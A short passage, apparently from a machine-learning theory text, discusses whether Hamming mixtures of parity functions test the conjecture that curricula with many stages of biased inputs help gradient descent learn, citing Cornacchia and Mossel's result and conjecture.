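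Hamming mixtures may be a harder test for the conjecture. These functions follow one parity on inputs with few −1s and another on the rest. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that curricula with a bounded number of biases do not help with this class, and conjectured that curricula with an unbounded number of stages make it efficiently learnable. If gradient descent could learn these functions from a long sequence of biases, but not from any mixture of the same biases, the benefit would come from the order of the biases.
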